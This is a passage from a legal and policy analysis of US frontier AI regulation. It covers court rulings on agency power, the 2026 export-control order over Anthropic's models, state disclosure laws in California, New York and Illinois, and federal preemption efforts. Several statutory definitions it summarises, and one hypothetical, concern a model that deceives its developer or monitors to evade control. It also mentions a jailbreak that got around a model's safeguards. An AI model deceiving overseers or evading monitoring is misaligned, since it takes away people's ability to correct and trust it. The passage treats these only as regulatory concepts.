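No court has struck down a federal frontier AI rule, because no agency finished one that reached a judge. The closest was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department issued on January 15, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It limited exports of advanced chips and would have placed model weights under export control. Commerce's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. The bureau said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status, but it did not cite any risk of losing in court.

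A judge has ruled for a frontier developer against the government at least once. Entrepreneur Loop's *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5* (2026) reported that on March 26, 2026, a federal judge temporarily blocked the Pentagon from designating Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as a "supply chain risk". The case concerned what the government buys and whom its contractors may use, so we can learn little from it about safety rules.

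Evidence on the weakness of agencies therefore has to come from other fields. Courts cited Loper Bright more than 400 times between June 28 and December 27, 2024. Craig collected all 10 Supreme Court decisions and all 111 federal appeals court decisions that cited it in that period, along with 121 trial-court decisions that discussed it seriously. She left out about 150 trial-court decisions that mentioned it only in passing.

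New rules usually failed in direct challenges. Judges fully upheld a new rule in six decisions and suspended one, sent it back to the agency or threw it out in 31 others, a failure rate of 83.8%. The 31 include the August 2024 suspension of the net neutrality rules. Craig also records a Texas decision that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had no authority to ban noncompete clauses, which stop workers from moving to a rival. That loss is a warning for AI regulation, because the FTC's general powers over business make it an obvious candidate to regulate AI companies under an old statute.

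The 83.8% figure exaggerates Loper Bright's effect. Several decisions concerned the same rule, and at least six blocked federal rules on gender identity. Craig thought many of the rules would have failed under Chevron too. Her sample also leaves out rules that nobody challenged and rules that judges upheld without citing Loper Bright. Agencies did much better with orders, the decisions they make in individual matters such as permits and enforcement. Judges upheld 54 orders and rejected 22 at least in part, a 71% success rate for the agencies. Craig's explanation is that orders usually apply a statute in the ordinary way, while rules are more likely to take it in a new direction. She wrote that if the pattern continued, agencies might almost entirely lose the ability to use old statutes for new problems.

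A later study found a smaller change. In *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, Goodwin and Holm (2026) studied 91 lower-court decisions from the new test's first 14 months that engaged with it in substance. They work at the Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank that favours strong regulation. They counted a case as an agency win if the judge accepted the agency's interpretation of the statute, even if the rule later fell for another reason. Agencies won 52 cases, or 57%. An earlier study by Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker found that agencies won 77.4% of the time where courts applied Chevron and 56% where they applied the weaker Skidmore standard.

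Their breakdown shows how much the result depended on the kind of statute:

| How the court resolved the case | Cases | Agency wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier ruling under Chevron had settled the meaning | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| The court found the statute unambiguous | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| The statute gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| The court chose the best reading of an ambiguous term | 49 | 27 | 55% |
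| All cases | 91 | 52 | 57% |

Judges discussed the Skidmore factors in 15 of the 49 cases in which they chose a best reading themselves. Agencies won eight of the 15, about the same share as in the other 34. Even when a court considers an agency's expertise, it seems to change few results.

The fall from 77.4% to 57% is only a rough measure. The older figure covers cases where judges had already decided to apply Chevron, and agencies and challengers probably now choose different disputes to fight. Goodwin and Holm also counted many kinds of statutory interpretation, including what counts as a "crime of child abuse", while Craig's worst figure covered only new rules. When Craig pooled all civil cases, agencies won 62.8%, much closer to the later result.

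For frontier AI, the table is more useful than the average. The discretionary wording of section 705 of the Defense Production Act resembles the language in the 18 cases where agencies nearly always won, so the 2024 reporting rule would have had good odds. If the department had tried to impose audits, a judge might have called the section clear and ruled against it. Agencies won only four of the 19 cases where judges called the statute clear. The samples are small, and challengers might fight harder against a rule that governs a wealthy industry, but the pattern suggests that the courts left the Biden administration's actual policy largely intact while making a more ambitious one harder to achieve.

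### What Washington does without a statute

Since 2025 the executive branch has mostly relied on voluntary arrangements. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities. A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order bars anyone from treating this arrangement as authority for mandatory licensing or approval before release.

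Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) describes an earlier draft that reportedly provided for up to 90 days of access. Trump pulled the draft on May 21, reportedly because he feared it would hold back American companies competing with Chinese ones. Officials apparently had this economic rivalry in mind when they cut the period to 30 days. The scheme is also voluntary, so a court would have little to strike down.

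Ten days after the order, on June 12, the Commerce Department went much further and sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to deny two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company believed that officials were reacting to a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It objected that the method was narrow and had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

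The department had used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a company now needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) said such letters are used fairly regularly to control semiconductor sales to China, but called the breadth of this one unprecedented. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called it the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. S&P Global (2026) reported that the official in charge of export controls told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to.

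The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that, under the export rules, a company can "export" technology just by releasing it to a foreigner in the United States. But someone who uses Fable sends a question and gets an answer, and never sees the model's weights or code. The department itself said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. The department could reply that foreign laboratories copy models by collecting masses of their answers and training on them, a method called distillation. But the same rules exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from this kind of export, even though an engineer can laboriously recover the source code from it.

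The department also relied on a regulation about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, although its letter covered foreigners from every country. It might have had a stronger legal basis if it had listed the models themselves as controlled items. The AI Diffusion Rule would have created the category that covered model weights, but the same administration had rescinded that rule a year earlier. One customer sued on June 23. Anthropic restored access on July 1, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

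The episode weakens the idea that fear of judges stops today's agencies from stretching old statutes. A large reservation is that Congress exempted most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review. Loper Bright interpreted those provisions, and Craig described it as an open question whether the decision's approach extends to cases under other statutes. Officials may have felt safer under export control law than they would have under the Defense Production Act.

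The letter also fell short of a safety rule because it did not specify which tests developers should run or what results would be acceptable, and it did not address the risk from American users. Just Security argued that, unless the government considers broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have only private, one-off orders like this one to use. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set by statute, with clear and public standards.

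On September 29, 2026, Trump and the chiefs of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that fits this argument. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no one can enforce it in court. The companies promised something close to the outside audits that an agency would struggle to impose under section 705. Like agency guidance, the accord does not displace state law.

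The following day, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The FTC can investigate under its existing powers without issuing a new rule. If Craig's figures for agency orders are a guide, it would stand a better chance in court with an individual case than with an industry-wide rule. The FTC can pursue a developer that misleads customers about its safety tests, but it would find it much harder to argue that the old statute requires any particular test.

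### Rules that agencies never propose

Defenders of the shift argument can argue that the lack of court defeats proves little, because agencies may hold back rules they expect courts to strike down. The Biden administration wrote its order sixteen months after *West Virginia v. EPA*, so legal caution could explain its modest reporting duty. But officials could also have chosen that duty simply because they thought the government needed to understand the technology before regulating it.

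The answer that legal caution held officials back could explain almost any silence, so testing it requires records that separate caution from a lack of interest. The most direct evidence would be legal memos from the Commerce Department or the White House showing that officials considered mandatory tests or audits in 2023 and 2024 and gave them up because of the major questions doctrine or the coming end of Chevron. Testimony from people who worked on the executive order could also show this. Researchers could also check the government's published lists of planned rules for any that agencies dropped or narrowed between June 2024 and January 2025, while the same President was in office. If caution was the cause, agencies with vague statutes should have retreated more than agencies whose statutes gave them discretion.

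The question is harder to study after January 2025 because the Trump administration showed little interest in regulating. It gave policy reasons for rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, and its June 2026 order opened by refusing to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". When it did want to control a model, it used a contested reading of the export rules within days of the model's release. A future administration that wanted binding safety rules but still had no statute from Congress would be a much better test. If it too asked only for reports, and its lawyers' memos gave the Supreme Court's rulings as the reason, that would be good evidence that the courts had shaped federal policy on frontier AI without striking down any rules.

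## What the states have enacted for frontier developers

Three states have passed laws for frontier developers, while Congress has passed none. California's took effect in January 2026. New York's and Illinois's take effect on the same day in January 2027, though Illinois postpones some duties to 2028. All three rely mainly on disclosure. A large developer must publish a document describing how it handles the worst risks of its models, and then follow it. None sets a level of safety that a model must reach before release. States have also passed laws on AI in hiring, chatbots and deepfakes, but those cover particular uses of AI rather than the developers of the largest models as such.

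### The bill that Newsom vetoed

California's first attempt, SB 1047, regulated the developer's conduct more directly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its 2024 analysis that the bill would cover models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train, and would require developers to set up governance programmes before training began. The committee saw the bill as an answer to a June 2024 open letter in which current and former OpenAI employees complained that AI companies had only weak obligations to share what they knew about the risks.

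The version that the legislature passed went well beyond sharing information. Before training a model, a developer would have needed the ability to shut it down completely. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable harm. It would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. The penalty for a violation that caused harm or threatened public safety could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $10 million for a model at the bill's threshold.

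The committee described the bill's target as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". This is also the bill's weak point, because a developer can promise to be careful before training, but neither the developer nor a judge can predict with much confidence what the finished model will be able to do. A ban on unreasonable risk needs an agreed way to measure risk, and in 2024 there was little agreement. Newsom's veto message called for better evidence, which left room for a bill that would help produce it.

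### The expert report and the turn to disclosure

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to develop a policy framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The group published its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, an article by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, says the report strongly emphasized transparency and reporting. MultiState thought this may have encouraged Senator Wiener, who had written SB 1047, to build the findings into his new bill, SB 53. He amended the bill accordingly in July.

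In its findings for SB 53, the legislature endorses the group's principles and refers to building a "transparent evidence environment". The reasoning is that lawmakers cannot sensibly write stricter rules while only the companies know how well their precautions work. Publication lets outsiders compare precautions, and incident reports show where they failed. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine concluded in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) that the act adopted key elements of the report.

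The group had recommended assessments by third parties, and the July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits of whether a developer followed its own safety protocols. The audits would not have started until 2030 because, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained, the auditing industry was still young. The act that Newsom signed on September 29, 2025 does not require audits. It requires a large developer to describe its approach to using third parties and to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing each new model. A developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by disclosing that.

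Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) called SB 1047 a stricter version of the new law, SB 53, but the two bills also differ in what the state can ask a court to decide. SB 1047 would have let the state ask whether a release was too dangerous, while SB 53 lets it ask only whether the developer made the required disclosures, told the truth and followed its own plan.

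### What SB 53 requires

The enacted text, reproduced in the legislative tracker GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall only on a "large frontier developer", which, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The test therefore moved from the cost of the model to the company's revenue. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a very expensive model and still face only the lighter duties. In its findings, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and may then need further legislation.

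Nearly everything else depends on the definition of "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of these things:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
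- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The words about human oversight narrow the definition considerably. If criminals used a model to write the code for an attack on a power grid but directed each step themselves, the damage would seem to fall outside the definition. So would harm from information that was publicly available elsewhere in much the same form.

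Under the act, a large developer must publish a frontier AI framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the capability thresholds at which the company considers a model dangerous, the precautions it then takes, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks from using models inside the company before release. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

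The company must also comply with its own framework, so a voluntary promise becomes a legal duty. But the company writes the standard that the state enforces, and a lawyer who wants to avoid penalties will advise writing it loosely. The duty to justify changes publicly slightly discourages companies from weakening clear commitments. The strength of this effect depends on whether journalists, customers and investors read the documents.

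Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. For a smaller developer, this covers little more than the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It may put all this in the "system card", the technical document that leading companies already publish with a new model. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its choice. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and keep the full text for five years.

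**Incident reports.** A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents. Three require that harm has already happened: theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. Under this definition, a developer would not have to report the theft of a leading model's weights if nobody was hurt. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. It is the only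 kind that includes near misses, which regulators most need to hear about when a technology has few but very large accidents.

**Enforcement.** Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. For a company just over the revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that conceals an incident breaks the act but is not subject to the act's own penalty.

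The whistleblower provisions let an employee go to court without waiting for the attorney general. They protect staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger or a violation of the act. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal or other retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it.

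Only California's legislature can change the definitions that determine who counts as a frontier developer, though from January 2027 the state's Department of Technology will recommend each year whether it should. This avoids any argument over an agency's authority, but the legislature will have to pass a new bill whenever the threshold of 10^26 training operations goes out of date.

### New York's version

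The legislature first passed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in a different form. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that this version covered models that both met the 10^26 threshold and cost more than $100 million to train, much as SB 1047 would have done. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 with a memorandum that criticised it for imposing broad duties "without adequate specificity", and announced that the legislature had agreed to changes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The agreement replaced the cost test with a $500 million revenue test and lowered the penalties (Loring, *New York's RAISE Act*, 2026). Hochul signed the new text on March 27, 2026.

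That text, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), repealed the original article and replaced it with one that uses California's definitions, often word for word. The frameworks and transparency reports that the two states require are very nearly identical, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* described them as identical. New York's developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each of the ten subjects, while California's must describe how they approach them, and a New York court might one day find that difference significant.

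The larger differences concern incidents and administration. New York requires an incident report within 72 hours and California within 15 days, and New York's period can start earlier. It runs from when the developer knows enough for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, while California's runs from "discovering" the incident. Suppose engineers find signs on March 1 that a model has been deceiving its monitors, have good reason to believe it by March 3, and confirm it on March 10. The New York report is due on March 6. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident on March 10, which would make the report due on March 25.

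New York also creates an office to run the law, inside the Department of Financial Services, which mainly regulates banks and insurers. From 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it files a disclosure statement and pays its share of the office's costs. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, contacts and main owners, not safety, and the act gives the office no grounds for rejecting a complete one, so the requirement is closer to registration than to a licence. A company that fails to file faces a fine of $1,000 a day, which the office can impose after its own hearing; *Jarkesy* does not bind state agencies. For more serious violations, the attorney general has to go to court to get a penalty, and can seek up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones.

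The office can write rules to implement the act, and may consider new reporting or publication duties if they would promote safety and transparency. New York's legislature has given a named agency express power over a new subject, as *Loper Bright* invites Congress to do. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, lists this power among the main features of the final act. Rules made under it could cause New York's requirements to diverge from California's again, even though the two statutes now share most of their wording. The act has exceptions for academic research at the state's universities, and unlike California's it has no whistleblower provisions.

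### Illinois and the outside audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. At the signing he blamed Congress and the President for failing to pass a similar law, the Daily Herald reported. The governors of California and New York gave much the same reason for their laws. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois law follows those two in its definitions, thresholds and structure, but it has stronger duties on internal whistleblowing and bars local AI rules. Its main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identified as the first such mandate in any state.

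The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, would require each large developer to hire an auditor with access to expertise in frontier model safety, starting January 1, 2028. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to everything it reasonably needs, including the unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may require it to read them on the premises and take no copies. The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

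The auditor checks whether the company met the disclosure duties and followed its framework. It does not judge whether the framework is strict enough or the model safe, so a developer with a vague framework could pass every year. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do for their financial accounts. Still, the audit adds a check that the California and New York laws lack, because an outsider compares the public documents with the unredacted ones, which even the attorney general may not otherwise see. A company that has misdescribed its practices therefore runs a real risk of being caught.

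Illinois's audit is milder than the hypothetical federal audit rule under the Defense Production Act. An Illinois auditor cannot hold up a release, and the Illinois act requires the developer to publish the auditor's recommendations but not to follow them. Illinois stopped there because of what its lawmakers wanted or could pass, not because of a limit on any agency's power.

The Senate's text requires reports within 72 hours, as New York does, to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and to the attorney general. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says that only the attorney general can enforce the law, and that a first violation can cost a developer as much as $1 million and a later one as much as $3 million.

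### California's laws on auditors

California returned to third-party assessment in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for auditors' competence and independence. Auditors that meet the criteria may apply for designation as an "independent verification organization". The agency must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. It must also prepare procedures for suspending auditors that misrepresent themselves or have conflicts of interest. Designated auditors will report on their methods every year.

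The act expressly does not require any company to have an audit to develop or deploy a model. But if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the company had an audit under a recognised standard is relevant to the case, though it does not settle it, which gives a careful company a modest reason to pay for one.

An earlier, more ambitious version of the bill would have set up a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission to write standards for assessing models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final act instead gave duties to an existing agency. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, called the result a voluntary framework that carried out one of the expert panel's main recommendations. AB 1405 covers the auditors' conduct. CIO Dive described it as creating a state registry of AI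 auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

Illinois's audit duty starts on the day of California's deadline for publishing its criteria, perhaps by coincidence. If the Illinois developers hire auditors that California has designated, California's voluntary scheme could supply auditors for Illinois's compulsory one.

### The laws compared

| Law | Status | Who is covered | What they must publish | What they must report, and when | Enforcement |
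|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Redacted safety protocol | Safety incidents within 72 hours | Attorney general; up to 10% of the model's computing cost, 30% for repeats |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Safety framework; report with each new model | Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk; internal-use risks every three months | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation |
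| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 1, 2027 | Same thresholds as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is at risk; internal-use risks every three months; disclosure statement every two years | Attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million. Office fines of $1,000 a day for not filing the statement |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 | Same thresholds as SB 53 | Same, plus a summary and redacted copy of the yearly audit | Incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is at risk; internal-use risks every three months | Attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million |
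| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026; criteria due by January 1, 2028 | Auditors that seek state designation | Nothing by developers; the state publishes its criteria | Designated auditors report yearly | Loss of designation; no penalty on developers |
| California AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | AI auditors | Nothing by developers; the state keeps a registry | Nothing by developers | No penalty on developers |

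The state laws use the same computing threshold as the Commerce Department's unfinished reporting rule, but their requirements differ. No state requires advance notice of training runs or details of computing clusters, and the states require public documents, while responses to the federal rule would have been confidential. If the states had been standing in for a blocked federal agency, their laws would probably look more like its proposal. The shared threshold gives the shift argument some support, but the statutes seem to have been modeled on the California expert report and the industry's own practice, which the New York act's findings also cite.

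### Meeting a federal standard instead

SB 53 lets a company satisfy one section of the act, on critical safety incidents, by meeting a federal standard. The company would still have to publish its framework and transparency reports under California law. Before a company can use this option, the Office of Emergency Services must adopt a regulation that designates a particular federal law, regulation or guidance document. That document must address catastrophic risk, and its reporting requirements must be at least substantially equivalent to California's. The developer then declares to the office that it will follow the federal standard.

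Suppose a federal agency published guidance that called on developers to report serious incidents to it within ten days, or within a day if lives were at risk. If California designated that guidance under SB 53, a developer could choose to follow it and report only to the federal agency, since the federal standard need not require a report to the state. California might then learn of an incident late or not at all. But if the developer missed the ten-day deadline, it would violate SB 53, and California's attorney general could sue, even though the federal guidance itself is not binding.

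New York's act has a similar option, also limited to incident reports. Developers must send the state office a copy of every report when they send it to the federal authorities, so the state gets the same information. The ten-day guidance would almost certainly not qualify in New York, because ten days is not substantially equivalent to the act's 72 hours.

The Illinois Senate's text goes furthest in deferring to federal standards, because a company that meets a designated one is treated as complying with the whole act, including the duties on frameworks and audits. But its conditions are stricter, since the federal standard must itself require equivalent independent audits as well as incident reports. The White House accord calls for an external auditor, but as reported it contains no deadlines for reporting incidents, so it would probably not qualify.

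SB 53 also does not apply where valid federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. A clause in a contract to sell models to the Pentagon could therefore exempt the developer from a particular California duty. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity.

### Bills that have not become law

Lawmakers have proposed other frontier bills, including one by Representative Doug Fiefia in Utah that has not become law. In Illinois, Representative Daniel Didech introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which would put frontier developers and large chatbot providers under one statute, with audits for the developers. Another Illinois bill would treat a developer's safety protocol as sufficient if the developer agreed to be bound by the safety requirements of the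 European Union's AI Act or made a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

The proposal that would change most is the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 10456* (2026), introduced in May 2026 by Senator Andrew Gounardes, who had also sponsored the rewritten RAISE Act. It would require the new office to adopt regulations by July 1, 2028 that set minimum standards for developers' frameworks, "in order to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", and to review them every year. A company could then no longer comply by following a weak plan of its own. The wording comes close to SB 1047's test of unreasonable risk, but a regulator would decide in advance what it meant, after reading several years of published frameworks and incident reports.

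## What can override a state AI law when Congress has not acted

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois let developers meet some duties by following a federal standard, but only if the state has accepted that standard. Opponents of state AI laws, including the Trump administration, want to override those laws whether or not the states agree. A new act of Congress could do that. Without one, opponents need either a federal agency with the power to issue a binding rule, or a judge who finds that the state law conflicts with an existing federal statute or the Constitution.

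### How an agency displaces state law

Administrative preemption, the displacement of state law by a federal agency, has four requirements. Congress must have given the agency power over the subject. The agency must stay within the statute and follow the required procedure. Its action must have the force of law, as a regulation or an order deciding a particular case does. Finally, the state law must conflict with that action.

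All of these steps succeeded in *Fidelity Federal Savings & Loan v. de la Cuesta* (1982). California's courts had restricted "due-on-sale" clauses, which let a mortgage lender demand full repayment when the borrower sells the house. Congress had given the Federal Home Loan Bank Board broad power over federal savings and loan associations, and in 1976 the Board issued a regulation allowing them to use such clauses. The regulation did not require the clauses, so a lender could have obeyed both governments by leaving them out. The Supreme Court still found a conflict because California had taken away a choice that the Board wanted lenders to have.

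A federal agency with the power to preempt state law could displace a state's AI rules without adopting strict rules of its own. It could issue a regulation letting frontier developers decide how much to publish about safety, then argue that California's SB 53 conflicts with it by taking that choice away. One regulation could override conflicting laws in all fifty states without a vote in Congress, so Rubenstein thinks the limits on this power deserve close attention.

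The most important limit on a federal agency's power to override state law is that Congress must first have given the agency authority to act. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the FCC had told the states to use its method for calculating how fast telephone equipment loses value, which affects what customers pay for local calls. The Supreme Court ruled against the FCC because the Communications Act left local service to the states. The Court wrote that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress confers that power.

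The Court is also slow to find a conflict that the agency has not stated. In *Hillsborough County v. Automated Medical Laboratories* (1985), a Florida county adopted rules for blood plasma centres that went further than the federal ones. A company argued that the federal rules were so detailed that they left no room for the county's. The Court disagreed because agencies write detailed rules about nearly everything they regulate, and under the company's theory almost any federal rule would prevent states from regulating.

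*Mozilla v. FCC* (2019) is the closest precedent for a federal agency that wants less regulation from both itself and the states. When the FCC repealed its net neutrality rules in late 2017, it also barred states from adopting the same rules or stricter ones. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the repeal but struck down the blanket ban on state rules by a 2–1 vote. The court held that the FCC could not impose the ban because it had given up most of its authority over internet access by reclassifying the service. The FCC could still argue that a particular state law conflicted with federal policy. California's net neutrality law later survived a challenge in the Ninth Circuit.

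Guidance and executive orders cannot preempt state law, because neither creates law that binds private companies. The Supreme Court wrote in *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018) that every form of preemption rests on a federal law regulating private conduct. Rubenstein argues that if guidance could preempt, an agency could override a state law with a document that did not bind any company.

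The rulings that narrowed agency power also protect state AI laws. To preempt SB 53 by regulation, an agency would need a statute that gives it authority over what frontier developers disclose. A judge might also require that authorization to be clear, because displacing several states' laws on a closely watched technology would look like a major question.

### Executive Order 14365

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, on a national policy framework for AI, on December 11, 2025. The order could not displace state laws by itself, so he told several agencies to use powers they already had or might have.

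According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order created an AI Litigation Task Force at the Justice Department whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. Attorney General Pam Bondi announced it on January 9, 2026. The task force does not create new law, so it must persuade a judge that a state has violated the Constitution or an existing federal statute.

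It also lasted only nine months in that form. On October 13, 2026, Bondi's successor, Todd Blanche, merged it into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The new task force coordinates cases against foreign governments, criminal organisations and fraudsters that misuse AI. It took over the old group's staff and open matters and still handles civil suits that the department brings. Cases against states can therefore continue, but they are now a small part of its work.

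Trump ordered the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days and to announce that states with such laws could not receive non-deployment funds from BEAD, a $42.45 billion programme that Congress created in 2021 to extend fast internet service. States spend most of their BEAD money on building networks, and non-deployment funds are the remainder, which can go to related purposes. The order, as quoted by the National Law Review, applies the restriction "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

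Whether the federal government can withhold broadband money from a state over its AI law is largely unsettled. Congress can attach conditions to federal grants, but the Supreme Court has held since 1981 that it must state them unambiguously, so that a state knows what it is agreeing to. The 2021 statute is about broadband, not AI. When the first Trump administration tried to withhold police grants from cities that would not help with immigration enforcement, several federal appeals courts ruled that Congress had not authorised the conditions, although the Second Circuit, which covers New York, disagreed. A state that lost broadband money over an AI law would raise the same objection and have a good chance of winning.

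Even a lawful condition on federal funding would leave a state's AI law in force, because the state could keep the law and give up the money. California could do that more easily than a poor rural state that has not yet passed an AI law. The funding threat will therefore probably do more to discourage new laws than to remove the three frontier acts.

Trump also directed the FCC to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. This part of the order came closest to the frontier laws, which consist largely of reporting and disclosure duties. But the FCC regulates communications. It can preempt state requirements that stop a company from providing telecommunications service, and a duty to publish a safety framework doesn't do that. The Sixth Circuit ruled in 2025 that even internet access lies outside the agency's main regulatory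 powers, which makes any claim to regulate companies that train AI models look weaker still. Soon after the order, state attorneys general told the FCC that it lacked authority to preempt their laws, and *Mozilla* supports their position.

### The FTC's claim about deception

The FTC had a stronger legal basis than the FCC because Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices, gives it authority over AI companies. Trump gave the agency 90 days to explain when state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models conflict with that ban (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). The deadline fell in March. On July 1, the commissioners voted 2 to 0 to publish a draft, the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (FTC, 2026), and they took comments until July 31.

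Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the reasoning. AI companies have told the public, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give the best and most accurate answer they can, and customers rely on that. A company therefore deceives its customers if it secretly trains a model to serve some other aim, such as correcting what it sees as historical injustices in its answers to factual questions. Ordinary hallucinations, the errors a model makes because of its technical limits, do not count as deception because nobody chose them.

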